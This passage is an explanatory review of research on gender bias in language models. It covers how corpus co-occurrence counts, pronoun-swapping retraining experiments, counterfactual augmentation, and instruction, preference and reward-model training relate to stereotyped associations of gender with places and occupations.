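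In the second task, the models described the typical employees and users of the same six places for market research. Here Su and colleagues wanted the profiles to reflect who actually uses each place. Only 5 percent of DeepSeek's profiles, 13.5 percent of GPT-4's and 20 percent of Qwen2's matched the real-world tendency. Most of the other profiles did not mention gender.

A profile that leaves out gender is incomplete rather than false, so "accuracy" is a harsh word for this measure. Models that nearly always pick women for the beauty salon in the forced choice usually leave gender out when they describe its customers. The salon's share in C4 is a single number, so it cannot match both kinds of answer.

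Stories show differences that neither task measures. For each place, GPT-4 wrote 30 short stories about a man, 30 about a woman and 30 about both. In private places, men were the ones acting in 81 percent of cases and women in 51 percent. In public places the figures were 80 and 50 percent, so the difference does not seem to depend on the type of place. Counting gender words near "kitchen" could not detect this difference, because a woman who cooks and a woman who is waiting for dinner count equally.

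### Sentences with no gendered words

The base rate of "he" and "she" could explain some of the preferences that Belem and colleagues found in sentences without strongly gendered words, but their results for individual models show that it cannot explain all of them.

The table below gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model clearly preferred "she", minus the percentage in which it clearly preferred "he". The first three columns are for sentences that ChatGPT wrote with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 words. The last column is for WinoBias, an older set of sentences about people in different occupations, excluding those with strongly gendered words.

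| Model | Up to 5 words | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +58 | +37 | +37 | −72 |
| OLMo 7B | +48 | +39 | +47 | −72 |
| Pythia 12B | +21 | +18 | +30 | −55 |
| GPT-J 6B | +13 | +22 | +30 | −45 |
| Llama 2 70B | −27 | −6 | +7 | −65 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −22 | −3 | −62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −26 | −3 | −63 |

All seven models prefer "he" in the sentences about occupations, as a higher base rate for "he" would predict, but four of them prefer "she" in the new sentences. Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, the corpus that Belem and colleagues used to choose their words, so a difference in training text is a poor explanation for those two models' results.

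The position of the pronoun may be. In the sentences of up to 5 or 10 words, the pronoun is usually the first word, whereas in WinoBias it typically comes after nine others. A model's probability for a whole sentence is

p(sentence) = p(first word) × p(the rest | first word).

If the first word is "He" or "She", the first factor contains the base rate and the second does not. But a model can only give the first word a probability if something comes before it. OPT, Llama 2 and Mixtral normally place a marker at the start of every text. The other four models normally do not, so the usual calculation skips the first word.

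This would fit the table well. The three models with a marker prefer "he" in the shortest sentences, and their preference shrinks as the sentences get longer and the pronoun comes first less often. For the four without a marker, the calculation would compare only how likely the rest of the sentence is after "She" and after "He", which leaves out the base rate, as a normalised share does. The same test would then produce scores that behave like raw shares for the first group and like normalised shares for the second.

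Belem and colleagues have released their code, so readers could check whether they added a marker for every model. Even if they did not, it would still be unclear why the rest of a sentence is more likely after "She". They found no pattern in the sentences that explained the preferences. A stricter limit on gendered words changed the proportion of sentences without a clear preference by at most 1.3 percentage points in the shortest set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

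### Answering a question and writing a script

Models can also skew toward different genders depending on whether they are asked about gender or write text in which it comes up. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performed each role in their country, then asked the models the same question.

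The models' answers were close to the survey's, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The researchers then asked the models to write pieces for films, podcasts, videos and other media about a person performing the role, without mentioning gender. The correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23 on average, and the characters were more often men.

On a percentage scale, the average role was 44 percent male when the models answered the question and 66 percent male when they wrote. This conversion relies on the assumption that "most often done by men" means 75 percent, so the exact difference is uncertain. The difference was largest for cooks, who were 16 percent male in the models' answers and 79 percent male in their writing.

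Kazemi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates a model's existing preferences. If the model's choice depended on a single word with a 60 percent probability of being male, this setting would raise that probability to 79 percent. But it would also push a role that already leans female further in that direction, so it cannot explain the change for cooks.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. For the three countries outside the United States, the shift was small and not significant in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. Grammar does not obviously explain these differences, since the shift was large in both Hindi, where verbs often reveal a person's gender, and Yoruba, which uses the same pronoun for women and men.

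Instructing the models to include balanced representation made most of them favour women instead, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking them to match the country's actual demographics avoided this but brought no reliable improvement.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in stories (*From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, 2025). They asked six models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 100 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 58 occupations and men in only 5. The median male share was below 20 percent for every model, compared with 47 percent in American labour statistics.

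Yet the order of the occupations stayed close to the stereotype. Chen and colleagues compared it with people's ratings of how male or female each job is and with labour statistics, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.63 and 0.73 for the ratings and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the labour statistics. A model can thus portray most lawyers and programmers as women and still portray nurses as women more often.

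The overall share of male characters can show whether a model follows raw or normalised shares, but the order of the roles alone cannot. With twice as many words for men as for women in the training text, characters in a role with no special link to either gender would be male about 67 percent of the time under raw shares and 50 percent under normalised ones.

The stories from Chen and colleagues match neither level. Almost every occupation shifted towards women, and the most likely cause is the models' later training, since all six had been tuned to follow instructions. The 66 percent from Kazemi and colleagues is close to what raw shares would give, but their models had also been through later training, and people associate many of the roles with women.

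Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the imbalance in films and television, where about three in four characters are men. They did not count gender words in any training text, so this remains a guess. A direct test would be to count these words near "cook" in Hindi, Yoruba and English web pages. If the guess is right, men's share of the raw counts should be clearly higher in Hindi and Yoruba text than in English text about the same countries.

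## What happens when the data or the later training is changed

OLMo's output closely follows the gender shares in its training corpus, but this correlation does not show that the counted sentences caused the model's bias. Most large collections of English text probably rank nurses, cooks and plumbers in roughly the same order by women's share, so OLMo's output would also correlate with a corpus it was not trained on. A model could also learn to link men with garages indirectly, through words that appear near both, such as "engine" and "tools".

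Researchers can test for a cause by editing the text and training again. They take a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and continue its training twice, once on the original pages and once on the edited ones, in the same order. If only the pronouns differ, any difference between the two models comes from the pronouns or from chance. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results even from repeated runs on identical text, which they attribute to spreading the work over many processors, so they ran each version several times. They also note that a cause found this way may not be the only one.

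### Replacing "he" with "she" late in training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the end of training for four models, starting from an earlier checkpoint and replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had originally trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The researchers repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent of training. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 percent.

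They used two tests of bias. For sentences from WinoBias, they asked the model which pronoun could replace an occupation, for example "him" or "her" for "the librarian". A model that always picks the stereotyped pronoun scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

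The WinoBias score fell at all four sizes, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. Biderman and colleagues show the scores in charts without giving the numbers. They leave open whether the jumps in the CrowS-Pairs scores during training are real or a sign that the test is unreliable. The change did not greatly reduce general ability, as measured by accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

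The edited text had almost no masculine pronouns left, so it was far from balanced. A model that had only learned to produce "her" more often would also score lower on WinoBias. Suppose the stereotyped answer is "him" for 100 questions and "her" for another 100, and a model produces the stereotyped answer 70 times in each group, for a score of 0.7. If its output then becomes "her" every time, it matches the stereotype on 100 of the 200 questions and scores 0.5, which looks like a complete absence of bias even though the model has only stopped producing "him".

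But a general shift towards "her" can't push the score below 0.5 as long as the model favours "her" more for librarians than for movers. The reversal in the largest model is therefore the best evidence from this experiment that editing pronouns changes the links between gender and particular jobs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the edit would be more effective in larger models because they learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but they did not test this.

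### Editing only the pages that name an occupation

Nadkarni and colleagues made a much smaller edit and retrained two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, over short stretches early in pre-training. They also used WinoBias, but asked the model which person a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model has to say which of the two "she" is. They selected sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one.

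They then edited the pages that named the occupations in those pairs. For mostly male occupations, they changed all men's pronouns on the page to women's. In separate runs, they did the reverse for mostly female occupations.

| Model | Pronouns changed | Pages edited | Tokens changed | Sentence pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Men's to women's | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| 7 billion | Men's to women's | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
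| 1 billion | Women's to men's | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7 billion | Women's to men's | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

Bias fell in all four cases, and more in the smaller model. Some of the bias would probably have disappeared in any rerun, because the researchers had picked pairs on which the model happened to be biased. They accounted for this by comparing the results with reruns on the original text. The results for the larger model are less certain because it was tested on only 18 pairs, so a change in one pair shifts the result by almost 6 percentage points.

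The pronouns on an edited page did not have to refer to the worker, so the edit changed the quantity that a whole-page co-occurrence count measures. The model's bias changed with it. This directly supports the idea that such counts capture something a model learns from, at least early in training. Neither model continued to the end of pre-training on the edited text, so the effect might fade as the model trains on more unedited pages.

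An experiment on facts suggests that co-occurrence only partly explains what a model learns. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced pages that mentioned, for example, both "Paris" and "France", just before a model would have learned that Paris is the capital. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every page that mentioned either name, which was up to 44 percent of the pages. If gender works the same way, editing every sentence that contains both "she" and "kitchen" would weaken the association but not remove it.

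### Equal mentions and equal associations

An edit can give women and men equally many mentions overall, or it can remove the links between gender and particular places. Take the invented corpus with twice as many men's words as women's, where "kitchen" has 60,000 co-occurrences with men's words and 50,000 with women's, and suppose that "garage" has 40,000 and 10,000. The table gives women's shares before and after three possible edits:

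| Edit | All gender words | Kitchen, raw | Garage, raw | Kitchen, normalised | Garage, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 45% | 20% | 62.5% | 33% |
| Double the women's words everywhere | 50% | 62.5% | 33% | 62.5% | 33% |
| Match each place to the base rate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every page | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the women's words equalises mentions but doesn't change the difference in normalised share between the kitchen and the garage. Matching each place to the base rate removes that difference, but men are still mentioned twice as often as women. Only the swapped copies both equalise mentions and remove the difference between places. Someone who reported only the overall balance after the first edit could call the corpus fair, even though its stereotypes about places had not changed.

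Adding swapped copies is usually called counterfactual data augmentation. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) applies it to news sentences that contain one of 60 occupation words and a gendered pronoun or name. The researchers paired each sentence with its swapped version and continued the pre-training of BERT, an older kind of language model, on the pairs. This balances gender in the sentences about those occupations, but it doesn't change the original training text, including any gender imbalance around words such as "kitchen" and "garage".

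*Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), a survey, lists two drawbacks of the method. The larger dataset takes longer to train on, and blind swapping produces nonsense, such as a man with hot flashes from menopause. Swapping each page with a probability of one half, instead of adding a copy, would avoid the extra training time and give the same shares on average. The nonsense is harder to avoid. A program that changes only pronouns also turns "Dave parked his car" into "Dave parked her car", which leaves the name Dave linked to cars and suggests the car belongs to somebody else.

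Filtering out every page that mentions a man in a garage would lower the count, but it would also remove much of what the corpus contains about car repair. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that deleting many documents changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects, so it would be hard to attribute a change in the model to gender. Swapping pronouns affects the subject matter less, so it is better for finding a cause.

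### Instruction and preference data in OLMo

After training a model on instructions, developers may train it further on preference data, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. Thaler and colleagues compared the OLMo base model with OLMo SFT, which was further trained on instruction data, and OLMo Instruct, which was trained on preference data as well.

In the instruction data, 61 percent of the gender words near occupations were men's words and 39 percent were women's. The preference data also favoured men, with an average imbalance of 12.8 percent in the accepted answers and 20.4 percent in the rejected ones. Yet women's average share across occupations was higher in both tuned models than in the pre-training corpus, Dolma, by 10.5 percentage points in OLMo SFT and 27.1 points in OLMo Instruct. In the base model, it was 8.5 points lower than in Dolma.

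The data may explain the overall level in OLMo SFT. Women's share near the average occupation in Dolma is between 25 and 34 percent, so adding 10.5 points gives 36 to 45 percent, which includes the 39 percent in the instruction data. The same calculation puts OLMo Instruct at 52 to 61 percent, higher than the share in any of its training data. Preference training could still cause this, because it raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. If the rejected answers lean further towards men, training shifts the model away from men's words even though the accepted answers also lean towards men. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

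The results for individual sectors match the instruction data poorly. Computing leaned most strongly male there, with 72 percent men's words, while repair work had slightly more women's words than men's. OLMo SFT showed the opposite pattern, with computing close to an even split and women at only about 23 percent in repair.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that occupational stereotypes persist in the tuned models despite the overall shift towards women. Their scores for OLMo Instruct support this at the two ends of the ranking but less so in the middle. Converted to women's shares, some of the scores are:

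| Sector | Dolma | OLMo Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 13% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 32% |
| Transportation | 20% | 44% |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 68% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 70% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 81% |
| Healthcare support | about 50% | 87% |

Construction stays at the bottom and healthcare support at the top. But computing and engineering, which had fewer women's words than repair and transport in Dolma, are now far above those two fields. This fits the moderate to low correlation that Thaler and colleagues found between the tuned models and Dolma. Later training seems to have weakened the stereotype about technical professions more than the one about manual work.

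Some of the change may come from the prompts. The base model completed sentences such as "The plumber works", while the tuned models answered requests, for example to describe a specific plumber. A specific person needs a name, and a name usually implies a gender. The researchers needed unfinished sentences to get coherent text from the base model, but they could have given the tuned models the same sentences.

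Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 after each of three stages of later training. After training on instruction data, the odds that a character was female were about 2.3 times the base model's. They rose to 2.77 times after preference data and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. If half the base model's characters had been women, these ratios would mean 70, 73 and 76 percent. The share of female characters still differed between occupations at every stage.

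The base model again had a different kind of prompt, so the first and largest increase is hard to interpret. The later stages all used the same prompts, and the odds still rose by 20 percent and then by another 13 percent. Tasks with checkable answers have no obvious connection to writing about women, so the gender balance of the training data probably does not explain everything.

Female characters became more common, but stories about women gained less variety than stories about men. When the prompt stated the character's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after instruction data and no longer significant at the later stages.

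Scores on a different test hardly changed. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.7 percent of the CrowS-Pairs items on gender after training on instruction data, and in 65.9 percent after training on preference data. During reinforcement learning the figure stayed between 64.7 and 65.6 percent. The scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test used 320 sentence pairs and that the largest change was only four pairs. The two results come from different models, but they would be compatible even for a single model, which could put more women in its stories and still assign a higher probability to the same sentences.

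### Llama 3 and two reward models

Su and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning. The base model strongly favoured "men" for all 62 places, and the tuned model moved towards "women" for some of them. They describe this as a partial correction that leaves the main pairings of gender and place unchanged.

The base model preferred men in every place, even kitchens, which doesn't look like a set of stereotypes about places. The question ended with "Men or women?", so the model may have favoured the first option or the more common word. Even the tuned version often changed its answer when the order was reversed. Asking the base model in both orders would show how much of its preference is related to gender, and how much there was for tuning to correct.

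Su and colleagues also tested two reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards answers that people would rate highly. For each place, the researchers recorded whether "men" or "women" got the higher score. The two models agreed on 17 of the 19 private places and 35 of the 43 public ones. Both scored "women" higher for kitchens and laundry rooms, and "men" higher for garages and wine cellars. Each scored "men" higher for 38 of the 62 places, so chance alone would produce about 33 agreements instead of 52.

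The choices made by FsfairX and Skywork also resemble the C4 counts. Of the 20 places in the two published C4 lists, FsfairX's choice of gender matched the C4 counts for 15 and Skywork's for 16, while random choices would match for about 10. Both models chose men for the gym and women for the supermarket, the reverse of the C4 counts.

Su and colleagues take the reward models as a sign that this kind of training reinforces bias. That doesn't follow, because both models are, as their names indicate, versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, and may have inherited the associations from Llama's own training instead of learning them from human ratings. There is also no evidence that Meta used either of them to train the Llama model in the comparison. The forced choice is a problem here too, because Su and colleagues recorded only the direction of each preference, so a tiny difference in score counts as much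 as a large one.

To isolate the effect of later training, researchers would need to tune the same base model twice, once on the usual data and once on a version with the genders swapped, and give both tuned models the same prompts. For preference data, they could swap the genders in the accepted and rejected answers separately. These experiments should take much less compute than repeating pre-training, because the datasets are far smaller.

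### What an auditor can recommend

A corpus count is enough to support recommendations about the corpus itself. An auditor can ask the corpus's developers to publish the base rate and the shares for each place, and to remove template pages that produce much of an imbalance. If counts with and without C4's blocked-word list showed that the list removes more text about women than about men, the auditor could recommend a better filter. The auditor can also use the count to choose which places to test first in a model.

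If the purpose of rebalancing the text is to make a model fairer, the effect needs to be tested on the model. The pronoun experiments show that edited text can change a model during pre-training, but not whether the change survives later training. In OLMo, later training moved women's share by far more than the difference between Dolma and the base model. A count also can't be used to predict how an edit will affect general ability.

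For places, researchers could start from a checkpoint of a model trained on C4. They would swap the gender words on a random half of the pages that mention kitchens or garages, then continue training from the checkpoint several times on the original text and several times on the edited text. Before and after the same instruction tuning, they would measure the overall share of women in the output, the difference in that share between kitchens and garages, and general ability. Based on the computing times reported by Biderman and colleagues, repeating the last 7 percent of pre-training takes about 500 hours on a single graphics processor for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and about 2,300 hours for one with 6.9 billion.
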